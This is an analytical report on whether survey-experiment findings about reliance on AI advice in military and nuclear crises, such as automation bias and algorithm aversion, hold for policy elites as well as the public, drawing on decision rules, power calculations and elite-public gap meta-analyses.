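# Do public-sample findings on AI-assisted crisis choices hold for policy elites?

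## Who takes part in experiments on AI advice in crises, and why it matters

An AI decision aid is software that gives a person an assessment or recommendation but leaves the choice to them. Armed forces already use such aids in war. The United States relied on one, the Maven Smart System, to speed up targeting in its war against Iran (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin 2026, *What is Human in Judgment*). American nuclear commanders also want to use AI to warn of attacks and advise leaders. In the gravest case, satellite data indicate a missile launch from an adversary's territory, a program combines the data and rates an attack as likely, and a few people have minutes to decide whether to believe it and what to do.

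Researchers study how people treat AI advice in crises mainly through survey experiments, in which participants read about an invented crisis or work through a simulated task while the experimenter randomly varies some detail. Most participants are ordinary citizens, whom survey companies can recruit by the thousand. Horowitz and Kahn, for example, gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 future army officers, all cadets at one academy, and they describe behavioural research on military users as limited.

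In real crises, decisions fall to a policy elite, meaning the people who make, advise on or carry out foreign and defence policy. If they treat AI advice as citizens do, studies of citizens are cheap evidence about real crises. Otherwise, these studies could mislead a defence ministry about how often its officers will follow AI advice or which safeguards will help.

### From the warning centre to the head of government

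Public accounts of the American warning system are detailed enough to follow a single alarm from start to finish. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, begins with satellites whose infrared sensors detect the heat of rocket engines. Ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, to Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the country's nuclear forces from Omaha, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Early-warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. They have three minutes to make that judgement, according to a broadcast from Ideastream Public Media (2017). Ground radars provide an independent check, but they may not detect an intercontinental missile until about ten minutes after launch.

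Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI software to help the warning team by merging readings from many sensors, telling warheads from decoys and reducing false alarms. An operator would then see the software's conclusion as well as the raw signals. Simpler forms of AI are already used in early-warning sensors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*.

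Warning teams pass the alarm up to commanders, who bring in advisers to check it against other intelligence, then more senior officials and, if the threat still looks real, the president. In a sudden massive attack, Knight-Boyle writes, the STRATCOM commander or the officer in charge of the Pentagon centre would probably call the president at once. At this level, Saltini and colleagues foresee a single picture of events drawn from sensors, intelligence reports and communications, along with help in weighing responses. Planners would get target lists that change as new information arrives. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that STRATCOM's commander, Admiral Richard Correll, has also spoken of wargaming tools that quickly model missions for leaders.

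The president joins an emergency conference in which the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior officer) and other military leaders describe the threat and the options. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs American legislators, the president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Missiles from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in half that time, so some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

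A president may therefore never look at the AI system's output. The conference receives a general's summary of a commander's reading of an operator's report, and each of the three may have relied on software. If the operator trusts a faulty assessment, it can become "high confidence" several steps further up. Erskine and Miller (2026) point out in *Computer says, "war"?* that rival agencies are likely to build their own systems, so a leader might face competing AI assessments during a crisis.

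India has a Political Council under the prime minister, supported by an Executive Council, and Pakistan's National Command Authority is also a collective body under its prime minister. An experiment on lone decision-makers applies less well to such committees than to an American president.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, note that no legal framework requires nuclear-armed states to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether either country has acted on the statement. Even full compliance would not settle how much the people making the decision rely on AI. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders could end up merely endorsing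 outputs they can neither understand nor check.

### Who counts as an elite

Researchers use the word "elite" for people with very little in common. Kahn and colleagues studied cadets who were about 23 years old on average and were taking a compulsory course in international relations. The cadets stood in for officers because the army draws so many of its later leaders from their academy. Paul Lushenko, whose work Erskine and Miller introduce, asked serving American officers what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) gathered technology and regional experts to consider an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant. The experts wanted to know how it worked before they would trust its recommendations. Researchers on nuclear questions have also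 recruited members of parliament and government employees.

These participants hold different positions in the decision-making chain, and some are outside it. A cadet may one day run a shift in a warning centre but has not yet done so. A war-college student is an experienced officer who may soon advise a commander. Civil servants prepare options for ministers. American legislators may influence policy in calmer times but have no vote on a launch order. A think-tank analyst may have held office, may hold it later, or may never hold it. None of these samples consists of heads of government.

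The task participants perform matters as much as their job titles. The cadets sorted aircraft into friendly and hostile within seven or ten seconds, which resembles an operator's work, while arguing over a blockade with colleagues is closer to a meeting of advisers. A result from the aircraft task is therefore better evidence about the warning centre than about the president's conference, even if every participant is an officer.

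### What it means to rely on a machine too much or too little

Deference means adopting a machine's recommendation in place of one's own judgement. For example, an officer in a warning centre studies the sensor data and concludes that a signal is a satellite launch. An AI aid then labels it a missile attack, and she reports an attack. The term does not imply blame, since the aid may be right. A common measure of deference is the switching rate, the share of trials in which a person changes an initial answer after seeing advice.

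Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. The officer shows it if the aid mistakes sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust and she passes on the alarm, even though radars that should have detected the missiles by now show nothing. She also shows it if she fails to act on a real threat because the aid gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is relying on automated advice less than its accuracy warrants. The officer shows it if the aid correctly identifies a harmless research rocket but she reports an attack anyway, because an earlier mistake by the aid made her distrust it.

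Calibrated reliance means following advice to the degree that its accuracy, compared with one's own, justifies. Suppose the officer must choose between "attack" and "no attack". Alone she would be right in 70 cases out of 100, the aid is right in 90, and their errors are unrelated. The two will disagree in 34 cases, and the aid will be right in 27 of them. If she cannot tell good advice from bad, she does best to follow the aid whenever they disagree, although this means making seven errors that she would not have made alone. If poor conditions cut the aid's accuracy to 60 cases out of 100, they will disagree in 46 cases and the aid will be right in only 18 of them, so she should keep to her own view.

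Those seven errors make experiments harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues classify each trial by its outcome, counting it as automation bias when a participant follows incorrect advice and as algorithm aversion when a participant rejects correct advice. By this rule, the sensible officer in the example shows automation bias seven times. The researchers limit the problem by counting only the easier trials, in which participants could check the advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide. Officers assessing a nuclear warning have no such guide. The United States had several false alarms during the Cold War but never a real attack, so nobody knows from experience how often an aid would detect one.

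### Level, effect and calibration

Elites and the public can differ in their average answers apart from any experimental change (a baseline difference) or in how they react to such a change (a difference in treatment effects). A treatment effect is the change in an outcome caused by what the experimenter varied, such as whether the same advice is labelled as the work of an AI or a human analyst. Neither difference shows how well calibrated a group is, meaning whether it is right to follow the AI as often, or react to the label as strongly, as it does.

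The cleanest comparison comes from a paired experiment, which runs the same randomised experiment on an elite sample and a public sample. The figures below are invented and show the share of each group that followed a piece of advice.

| Group | Advice labelled "human analyst" | Advice labelled "AI" | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Officers | 20% | 30% | +10 points |

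Officers follow the advice less often than citizens do, by 20 percentage points with or without the AI label, but the label adds ten points in both groups. A planner who used the citizens' 50 per cent to forecast how often officers will accept a machine's recommendation would overestimate by 20 points, but could learn from the citizens alone how many points the label adds. In relative terms, however, the label's effect differs, since ten points is a rise of a quarter for citizens and of a half for officers.

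Small elite samples make such comparisons easy to misread. With 1,000 citizens under each label, the 95 per cent margin of error around the ten-point effect is about four points either way. With 100 officers under each label, it is about twelve points, so the officers' result could not be distinguished from zero. The two effects are identical and only their precision differs, so these results would not show that the label sways the public but not officers. A claim that the groups react differently needs a test of the difference between the two effects.

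The table does not show which group was better calibrated, because it does not record whether the advice was correct. The officers rejected 70 per cent of the advice labelled as coming from AI, while half the citizens followed it, so the officers did worse if the advice was always correct and better if it was always wrong. Only an experiment that varies whether the advice is correct, and records who follows it in each case, can settle the question.

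Many studies of elites include no public sample, so they cannot compare elites with citizens. Some are conjoint experiments, which vary many features of a described object at once to estimate the effect of each. An officer might read about imagined AI systems that differ in accuracy, purpose and degree of human oversight. This design can show which features raise or lower officers' trust, but not whether that trust is deserved when participants never have to act on advice that might be wrong.

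Expertise might make people rely on AI less, because they know the subject and the tool well enough to catch its errors. It might instead make them rely on AI more, because their work gets them used to such systems and leaves little time to reconsider.

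## How expertise could lower or raise reliance on machine advice

A colonel who has run a warning centre differs from the average survey respondent in at least four ways. She is better at reading sensor data, she may know more about AI, she is used to giving orders, and she will have to answer for a mistake. Studies that compare experts with the public often vary all four at once, although each could affect her reliance on an AI aid differently.

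### Four parts of expertise

People skilled at a task are right more often on their own, so they have less to gain from advice. A skilled officer should therefore overrule an aid more often than a beginner would, at least if the aid is no better than she is. She may also notice when a particular recommendation makes no sense.

An official who knows about AI can better judge how reliable a decision aid is. If she knows how often it is right and what causes it to err, she can follow its advice in clear conditions and ignore it in bad ones. Knowledge should lower reliance on a poor aid and raise reliance on a good one. However, a little knowledge could mislead her. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report a nine-country survey in which people with a middling background in AI were the most likely to switch to the AI's answer.

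Experience of command may make leaders surer of their own judgement and less inclined to take advice from anyone, human or machine. It also gives them influence over how much other people rely on AI. Lushenko (2026) points out in *AI, trust, and the war room* that military leaders set the norms that govern whether their subordinates adopt it.

Responsibility for the outcome changes the consequences an officer faces for each kind of error, though not the accuracy of the officer or the machine. Officers will rely on the machine more if they expect to be punished for ignoring it, and less if they expect to be punished for following it.

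### When switching is the right choice

The earlier example of an officer choosing between "attack" and "no attack" rests on a general rule. Suppose that the two are equally likely beforehand and that neither mistake is worse than the other. Her own answer is right with probability p and the aid's with probability q, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that the aid is right and she is wrong is q(1 − p), and the probability that she is right and the aid is wrong is p(1 − q). Given a disagreement, the aid is therefore right with probability

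q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)].

This exceeds one half only if q > p, so she should switch only if the aid is more accurate than she is. Sapir (1998), in *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence*, gives the rule for groups of any size, which weights each member's vote by ln[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds that the member is right. In a group of two, the more accurate member always outvotes the other.

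The table applies the rule to a novice who is right 55 per cent of the time and an expert who is right 75 per cent of the time, first with a mediocre aid and then with a better one.

| Accuracy of the aid | Person | Disagreements per 100 cases | Aid right when they disagree | Best response | Best switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Novice (55%) | 48 | 66% | Switch | 48% |
| 70% | Expert (75%) | 40 | 44% | Keep own answer | 0% |
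| 90% | Novice (55%) | 46 | 88% | Switch | 46% |
| 90% | Expert (75%) | 30 | 75% | Switch | 30% |

With the mediocre aid, the novice should always give way and the expert never should. With the better aid, both should always give way, but the expert still switches less often because she disagrees with it less often. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this second problem by measuring reliance only in cases where the person and the aid disagree.

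A low switching rate among experts therefore does not prove that they are biased against machines or that they are well calibrated. An expert who ignored the first aid did well, but if she also ignores the better one, she shows algorithm aversion and is right in 75 cases out of 100 when she could have been right in 90. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond AI advice* that AI now matches and sometimes beats human performance in medical diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and the detection of misinformation. An older finding that experts did well to ignore an algorithm may not hold for its successor.

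Real warnings do not meet all the assumptions behind the rule. The assumption that errors are unrelated matters least. If the officer and the aid tend to make the same mistakes, the percentages change, but she should still side with whichever is more accurate. The assumption that real attacks and false alarms are equally likely matters a great deal. Suppose that only one alarm in 1,000 is a real attack, and that the expert and the better aid each read the sensor data without allowing for this. If the aid's reading is "attack" and hers is "no attack", the probability of an attack is still only about 0.3 per cent. She would be right to think the alarm false, despite the aid's better record. How she should respond also depends on the consequences of missing an attack and of raising a false alarm, which are very different.

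The rule also assumes that people cannot tell good advice from bad. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) uses the example of an aid that is right two times out of three and a person who follows it two times out of three. With the same level of reliance, she could get every case right by rejecting only wrong advice, or just one in three by rejecting only correct advice.

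Berger and colleagues examined how well people make this distinction, using ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was correct and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong. If the expert in the table adopted the mediocre aid's answers at these rates, her accuracy would rise from 75 to about 76 per cent, so a selective expert can benefit even from an aid less accurate than herself. The novice's accuracy would rise from 55 to 62 per cent, short of the 70 per cent he could reach by always switching.

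In five of these datasets, the same people judged the same cases with and without AI advice, so Berger and colleagues could sort them by unaided accuracy. Weaker performers had more reason to accept advice, but the researchers found no systematic difference between high and low performers in their readiness to take it or their ability to judge it. The result comes from outside military work, with participants who included dermatologists and lay people recruited online, but it suggests that skill alone may not lead people to rely on advice in the way the rule recommends.

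### What draws people towards their own judgement

To apply the rule, a person has to estimate both her own accuracy and the aid's. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found that officials overestimate their own accuracy by a wide margin. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending advanced courses at four military colleges. Participants estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true only 57 per cent of the time. About two-thirds of the participants would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" to every question.

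Friedman did not offer his participants any advice, but the switching rule shows how such overconfidence could lead people to reject good advice. Suppose an officer is 90 per cent sure of a judgement, but judgements of that kind prove right 57 per cent of the time. An aid that is 70 per cent accurate contradicts her. By her own estimate, the aid has about a 21 per cent chance of being right, so she rejects its advice. Its actual chance is about 64 per cent, so she should take it.

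Overconfidence would lower officials' reliance on AI, but it may not set them apart from the public. Friedman compared officials with 775 people recruited online, who had taken the same survey as one group of American war-college students. When the online participants gave a statement an 80 per cent chance, it was true 55 per cent of the time, the same rate as for the officials. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the officials' figure pools many surveys with different questions. But if both groups are about equally overconfident, both will reject too much advice, and overconfidence will produce little or no gap between them. Training also reduced the officials' overconfidence. A randomly chosen group who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' errors became more cautious and more accurate.

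Power could create a gap between elites and the public where general overconfidence does not. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies, including one in which working professionals rated their own power and confidence and their co-workers rated how readily the professionals took advice. According to a summary from NYU Stern, the business school where two of the researchers worked, people with more power took less advice, mainly because they were more confident in their first judgement, and their final answers were less accurate as a result. A general might therefore discount a good AI assessment that a junior analyst would accept. But the general would presumably discount the analyst's advice too, so this is a reason to expect less reliance on advice of any kind, rather than a special aversion to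 machines.

Most people give advice less weight than they might. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets with over 17,000 participants who made an estimate, saw someone else's and could then revise their own. They moved 32 per cent of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality and 48 per cent of the way towards those who seemed good. Averaging the two estimates works best when both people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, so by that standard participants slightly underweighted even the advisers who seemed good. The adviser's description clearly affected how far people moved, so officers who have read an aid's test results may respond to it differently from citizens who have read one sentence about it.

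In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, confidence is hard to separate from competence. Before the real trials, participants completed five practice rounds and learned how many they had got right. Each additional correct answer lowered the rate of switching after AI advice by about one percentage point. The researchers treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence and had predicted that confident people would be harder to sway. But the score also measures skill, and skilled people ought to switch less.

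Professional identity is a more specific reason to resist a machine. An officer whose standing depends on her judgement may feel that accepting an algorithm's answer means admitting that others could do her job. This could explain why professionals in some experiments have discounted algorithmic forecasts, but so could overconfidence. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would have to attribute the same advice to a machine in some cases and to a respected colleague in others.

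Fear of blame can give an officer good reason to refuse a machine's advice even when refusing makes the decision worse. Lushenko expects that leaders who adopted a machine's recommendations could face anything from censure to removal from command if the war went badly. Suppose that superiors treat an error made on the machine's advice as three times as bad as an officer's own error. Following the aid is then in her interest only if it has at least a 75 per cent chance of being right. The mediocre aid's chance was 66 per cent for the novice in the table, so he would keep his own answer even though it was less likely to be right.

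### What draws people towards the machine

Blame can also increase reliance on the aid. If an error made against the machine's advice is three times as bad for an officer as one made in agreement with it, she will follow the aid whenever it has more than a 25 per cent chance of being right. The expert in the table would then defer to a mediocre aid that is right in only 44 per cent of their disagreements. Berger and colleagues point out that an algorithm cannot be legally accountable in the way a human expert can. An officer can still plead, however, that she used the tool she was given. Whether responsibility raises or lowers her reliance thus depends on which mistake her organisation punishes more, while an anonymous survey respondent is punished for neither.

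Heavier workloads increase reliance on machine advice because checking it takes time. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants switched their answers about three and a half percentage points more often on the harder trials, which gave them less time and a more obscured view of the aircraft. This need not be a bias, since people's own answers are worse under such conditions, which makes advice more valuable. The harder trials also always came after the easier ones, so participants may have grown used to taking advice.

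Professionals have far longer to get used to a decision aid. An officer who has seen an aid give the right answer on hundreds of shifts has good reason to trust it, and checking every output would waste her time. But she may stop checking altogether and miss a serious error. Long reliance may also weaken her own skill, a worry that Berger and colleagues raise about AI advice in general. If it does, then under the switching rule she should rely on the aid even more, and she will be less able to catch its mistakes.

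Doctrine can determine in advance whether individuals rely on machine advice. Horowitz and Kahn recall two accidents in 2003 that involved the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, and killed three people. Automated tracking and identification had failed, and crews routinely defaulted to the automated settings. An experiment on civilians, who have no such training, would miss this influence. It could also miss the opposite influence, a standing order to confirm every machine warning by other means.

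Friedman's survey also hints that officials might accept false alarms too readily. He asked some participants how likely a statement was to be true, such as that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others about its reverse. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to about 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they came to 110. The officials found it easier to believe a claim than to doubt it. If they treat an AI's "missile attack" label like a survey statement, they could find it more credible simply because it was put to them. Nobody has shown that they do, and their confidence in any view they had already formed could counteract the effect.

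### How to recognise dampening and amplification

Expertise dampens the response to machine advice if officers react less than citizens do, and amplifies it if they react more. The invented figures below show how often each group might adopt AI advice that contradicts its first answer.

| Group | Adopts correct advice | Adopts wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50% | 40% |
| Officers who discount advice | 30% | 20% |
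| Officers who spot errors | 50% | 15% |
| Officers who trust the tool by habit | 70% | 60% |

Officers who discount advice and officers who spot errors both rely on the AI less than the public does, so an experiment that recorded only the overall switching rate could not distinguish them. Those who spot errors clearly do better than citizens because they still follow all the good advice. Whether discounters do better depends on the quality of the aid. If they had the skill of the expert in the earlier table, they would end up right in 58 per cent of disagreements with the mediocre aid, compared with 56 per cent if they adopted advice as often as the public does. With the better aid, they would be right in only 42.5 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent.

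Officers who trust the tool by habit rely on it more than citizens do (amplification), and they adopt wrong advice almost as readily as correct advice. If officers instead adopted correct advice more often than citizens but wrong advice no more often, their extra reliance would seem to come from knowledge about AI.

Adding a group that receives the same advice from a human analyst would help explain why expertise might lower reliance on machine advice. Overconfidence and the habit of command should lead officers to discount the analyst's advice too, while professional identity should make them resist the machine's advice in particular.

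A gap close to zero supports "no difference" only if the margin of error is narrow, which takes a large sample of officers. Even then, opposing influences could offset each other, such as skill that lowers reliance and habit that raises it. Researchers can look for these by recording each person's accuracy without advice and testing what they know about AI. They can also randomly vary responsibility, for example by telling half the officers that a superior will review their decisions. They cannot assign rank at random, but they can compare senior and junior officers who are equally accurate without advice.

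## What earlier experiments show about elites and the public in foreign policy

Political scientists were running the same experiments on leaders and ordinary people long before studies about AI. These experiments have covered terrorism, lobbying, political violence and other topics, and the results give a rough idea of how often a finding about citizens also holds for officials.

### The case against citizens as stand-ins

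In *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) gave the same counterterrorism problem to military officers and to students at an American public university. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the officers. The officers were also more inclined to settle for a good enough option, while the students tended to look for the best one. The researchers concluded that student samples could lead scholars to accept ideas that would fail among real decision-makers and to reject ideas that would hold.

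In 2013 the political scientists Emilie Hafner-Burton, Alex Hughes and David Victor argued that much of the experimental evidence on how people make decisions comes from undergraduates, and that people with long experience of high-stakes choices may reason differently.

Defenders of student samples replied that critics had not shown why such differences matter. *In defense of studying college students* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, presents a paper that puts the burden of proof on the critics. The blogger adds that experiments probably suffer more from unrealistic situations than from the choice of participants.

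A little algebra shows what the critics would have to prove. Let T be 1 for participants who receive the experimental treatment and 0 for the rest, and let X measure some trait, such as knowledge of military affairs. Suppose that the outcome is

Y = a + bT + cX + dTX.

The treatment then changes the outcome by b + dX. If officers have an average trait value of X₁ and citizens of X₀, the two groups differ as follows:

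- baseline difference: c(X₁ − X₀)
- difference in treatment effects: d(X₁ − X₀)

A sample of citizens therefore gives a misleading estimate of the treatment effect only if the groups differ on a trait that also changes how people respond to the treatment, so that d is not zero. The officers' preference for action in the counterterrorism problem is only a baseline difference. Their readiness to settle for a good-enough option is a greater concern for research on AI advice, because people who do this might accept a program's first workable suggestion without asking for alternatives. But Mintz and colleagues' experiment was not about advice, so this is a guess.

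### Kertzer's count of 162 treatments

In a 2022 meta-analysis, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer combined evidence on treatment effects from 26 studies that ran the same randomized experiment on political elites and on either the general public or a convenience sample (people who are easy to recruit). He counted current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers as elites. The studies contained 162 treatments, only some of which concerned foreign policy. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) describe this method and re-examine the data in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*.

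For each treatment, Kertzer estimated the effect on elites and on the other sample, then tested whether the two effects differed. Baseline differences between the groups do not affect this test. The effects differed significantly for 39 of the 162 treatments, or 24 per cent.

Some of these differences will be due to chance. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, 162 tests would produce about eight significant results even if elites and citizens always reacted identically. Kertzer therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The procedure ranks the tests from the smallest p-value to the largest. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true difference were zero. The procedure then finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no greater than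 0.05 × k/162, and counts that result and all those ranked before it as significant. Nineteen differences (11.7 per cent) passed, so the nineteenth had a p-value of no more than about 0.006. Kertzer concluded that effects on elites and on the public do not differ significantly in size 88 per cent of the time.

The correction reduces the risk of reporting differences that do not exist, but it also misses some that do. Missed differences are the more serious error for a defence ministry that wants to rely on studies of citizens, so the uncorrected figure of 24 per cent also matters.

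Kertzer also compared attitudes, using American surveys from 1975 to 2018 that asked 5,741 foreign-policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public 1,504 matched foreign-policy questions. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. Once he adjusted for demographic characteristics, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. He attributes the gaps in attitude largely to the kinds of people who become leaders. For example, if leaders are more educated than the average citizen, and educated people favour trade agreements whatever their rank, leaders will favour them too, for reasons unrelated to holding power.

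Differences in age and education explain the gap, but anyone who uses a cross-section of the public to forecast how officers at a warning console would answer will still be wrong. A researcher could easily reduce the error by giving more weight to citizens who resemble officers in these respects.

Support among leaders and citizens can also be highly correlated across policies even when its level differs greatly between the two groups. If 30, 40 and 50 per cent of citizens support three policies, and 60, 70 and 80 per cent of leaders respectively support the same three, the correlation is perfect, but the groups are 30 points apart on every policy.

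### What survived the replication

Guntermann and Lenz published their plan before the analysis. They first removed 23 treatments that could not fairly test Kertzer's claim. For instance, one experiment on newspaper opinion pieces had contributed 16 comparisons, but 12 of them concerned subjects other than the piece's own, on which the researchers did not expect it to change views. Removing such cases hardly changed the result.

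The replicators then combined similar treatments within the same study, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. This reduced the comparisons from 139 to 90, but the number of significant differences rose from 16 to 21, as would be expected if many of the separate tests had been too weak to detect real differences. The table shows how the share of significant differences changes with the treatments included, and its last three rows use the combined treatments.

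| Treatments compared | Significant differences after correction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's treatments | 19 of 162 | 12% |
| Without the 23 unsuitable ones | 16 of 139 | 12% |
| With similar treatments combined | 21 of 90 | 23% |
| Only those that significantly affected the public | 12 of 28 | 43% |
| Only those that significantly affected elites | 19 of 30 | 63% |

Guntermann and Lenz judge that Kertzer's main finding holds after these checks. They also confirm his result on attitudes with a different method, comparing elite and public answers in the experiments' control groups. The answers correlated at 0.87 without any demographic adjustment, on subjects well beyond foreign policy. They single out the counterterrorism experiment by Mintz and colleagues as an exception, in which the two groups made very different decisions.

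The replicators' main reservation is that only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites, as the last two rows show. A treatment that affects nobody affects both groups equally, so it can't show whether leaders and citizens respond alike to something that does affect them. Perhaps participants were not paying attention, or the invented scenario did not engage them. Researchers can find out with a manipulation check, a question that tests whether the treatment changed what it was meant to change, but the replicators found one for only 13 treatments. The groups differed significantly on six of those.

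The rates of 43 and 63 per cent probably exaggerate how often the groups differ. Suppose a treatment has a true effect of five points on both groups, and a study has 100 officers in each condition. The officers' result will be significant only if chance inflates it to about 14 points, while a large sample of citizens will give a result close to five. Looking only at significant elite results therefore favours cases in which chance made the groups look different. Guntermann and Lenz themselves think the numbers are too small for strong conclusions. The 23 per cent in the middle row is a better starting point, although it too counts only differences large enough to detect.

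Some of those differences are important. In one experiment on political violence, ordinary people thought voters would reject candidates who supported it, whereas elites thought that supporting it might, if anything, help a candidate. Politicians who misjudge voters like this may encourage violence that costs them votes.

### How large a difference a small elite sample can miss

Suppose that researchers want to know whether an "AI" label changes how often people follow advice, and whether it does so equally for elites and citizens. They place 100 elites and 1,000 citizens in each of two conditions, and about half of the participants follow the advice. The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance error, is then as follows:

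- effect on elites: √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) = 7.1 points
- effect on citizens: √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) = 2.2 points
- difference between the two effects: √(7.1² + 2.2²) = 7.4 points

An observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 14.5 points, to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The next table gives the study's statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting a true difference of a given size.

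| True difference between the effects | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 10% |
| 10 points | 27% |
| 15 points | 52% |
| 21 points | 81% |

Researchers usually aim for a power of 80 per cent, which here requires a very large true difference, about 21 points. In the invented example at the start of the report, the AI label moved each group by ten points. If it had instead had no effect on officers, the true difference between the groups would have been ten points, and the study would have missed it almost three times out of four.

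Recruiting more citizens hardly helps, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the elite sample. To detect a ten-point difference with 80 per cent power, the researchers would need about 650 elites in each of two conditions, which is twice the membership of the House of Commons. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has only 11 per cent power.

Kertzer's count alone is therefore not enough to tell whether most treatments affect elites and citizens equally or whether moderate differences are widespread. If all 162 treatments had come from studies of this size, and the true difference had been nine or ten points every time, about a quarter of the tests would have been significant before correction, close to the 24 per cent he found. This does not mean that elites and citizens always differ by nine points, because the real studies varied in size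 and a few extremely precise ones found almost no difference.

Showing that two groups respond alike requires a different test. Researchers have to decide in advance what size of difference would matter, say ten points, and then show that the margin of error around their result excludes anything larger. A study with 100 elites in each condition could not pass with a ten-point threshold, because even if the measured difference were zero, the margin of error would be 14.5 points either way.

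### Paired studies of nuclear weapons

Surveys about nuclear weapons come closer than most to the decisions that would follow a missile warning, and several have included both elites and citizens. Smetana and Onderco's *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons* (2022) reports a survey of German citizens and members of parliament about nuclear sharing, the NATO arrangement under which American nuclear weapons are based in allied countries. The two groups differed on the use of these weapons, their withdrawal, the protection that nuclear powers extend to allies, and whether global disarmament is feasible.

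*German views on US nuclear weapons in Europe* (2021) reports more agreement between the public and elites, based on surveys of 2,020 Germans and 101 members of the Bundestag. Both groups doubted that the American weapons were militarily useful, disliked the idea of using them and included many people who wanted them removed. This is compatible with the differences found in other studies, because two groups can lean the same way in different proportions. With only 101 politicians, a figure near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way. If the researchers had split the politicians into two experimental conditions, the margin of error for a treatment effect would have been about twenty points.

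*Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) presented British citizens and parliamentarians with a hypothetical scenario and found substantial gaps between the two groups in support for both kinds of strike.

Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel experiments on American military officers and strategists and on two samples of the American public, one from before the war in Ukraine and one from after it began. The second public sample helps separate the war's influence from differences between professionals and citizens. The professionals were significantly more reluctant to support nuclear use. Citizens who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about the issue, were less supportive than other citizens and so closer to the professionals' view.

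These gaps are differences in level, so they do not show whether officers would react more or less strongly than citizens to a change such as a doubling of expected deaths.

Elite opinion on nuclear use can shift. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees. Public support made them significantly more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike against a country without nuclear weapons. It also affected whether they believed their leaders would order one. The experiment had no public sample, so it cannot show whether citizens would be easier or harder to sway than elites.

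Outside an experiment, leaders may not know what the public thinks. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared 4,852 American foreign-policy leaders with 13,687 members of the public across seven pairs of surveys. The leaders consistently underestimated public support for an active role abroad, apparently because they think of ordinary Americans as isolationist. In a paired experiment, they misjudged public opinion more than members of the public did. Few comparisons of elites and the public allow answers to be checked against the facts in this way.

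### How researchers recruit elites

Few people hold high office and those who do are busy, so researchers study the elites they can recruit. *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2020) covers how to design such studies and persuade elites to take part. In Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021), experienced researchers report that elites agreed more readily if they felt safe, for instance because the study was anonymous and had ethical approval, and if they understood what they stood to gain. The researchers also faced gender discrimination and were treated favourably because they were white, so a researcher's identity can affect which elites take part.

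Anonymity is a particular problem for research on AI advice because it removes the fear of blame, which is one of the main differences between an officer and an ordinary citizen.

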